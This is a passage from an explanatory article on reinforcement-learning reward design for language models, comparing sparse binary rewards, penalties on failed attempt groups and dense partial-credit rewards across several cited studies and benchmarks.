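RL-ZVP raised Qwen3-8B-Base from 83.0% to 89.7% on MATH-500 and from 20.0% to 24.6% on AIME 2025. Across six tests, the average gain over GRPO was 5.2 points for this model and 2.8 for a 1.7B model. RL-ZVP also rewards groups in which every attempt succeeds, so part of the gain may come from those groups.

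The only new information in these updates is that the checker marked every attempt wrong. RL-ZVP also uses the model's own uncertainty, but that doesn't indicate which approach is correct. On a problem with thousands of plausible wrong approaches, discouraging eight of them barely raises the chance of finding the right one. As with LENS, the penalty is more useful when the model keeps repeating a few mistakes.

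Penalizing wrong responses can also do harm. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that this sometimes lowers the probability of correct responses, or keeps it from rising as much. The experiment covered groups that contained correct responses, whose positive advantages can offset some of the loss, whereas a group in which every attempt fails has no correct responses to provide that offset.

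### When is a dense reward the better choice?

A dense reward helps most when a task has many parts and the model can complete each one some of the time. Suppose a task has ten independent parts and the model completes each one half of the time. It completes all ten in only 0.1% of attempts, so in 99% of groups of eight attempts, every attempt fails. But attempts within almost every group differ in how many parts they complete, and a program may be able to count those parts. A mathematics problem that depends on one difficult idea has no such parts to count.

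In *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026), giving credit for separate subtasks raised the best score on ScienceWorld, a text game of science experiments with up to 30 turns, by 11.5 points compared with the ordinary reward. On shorter question-answering and research tasks with little variety in their steps, the method behaved almost like ordinary training.

Dense rewards are also useful when the alternatives are impractical. For example, to start an agent halfway through a software repair, the trainer has to restore the files and processes to their state at that point. This isn't necessary when the reward compares the agent's final patch with a reference. SRL's step-by-step similarity reward also gives a signal on problems the model has never solved, though its lead over RLVR was small in the larger samples.

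The clearest success on problems the model never solves used a dense reward only temporarily. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model on families of programming tasks that it had never solved. The model learned nothing from the binary reward alone. It began to improve when rewarded for the share of tests passed, but progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1% of programs passing every test. The researchers then switched to the binary reward. After a long period with little visible progress, the model suddenly found the key strategy and went on to solve nearly all the tasks.

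Li and colleagues had tried a similar switch on ordinary programming problems and found no benefit. Their models already solved many of those problems, so the binary reward gave a signal from the start. The problems also had less in common. When tasks share one strategy, a model that discovers it on one task can use it on the others, so the pass rate is needed only until the model finds its first few complete solutions.
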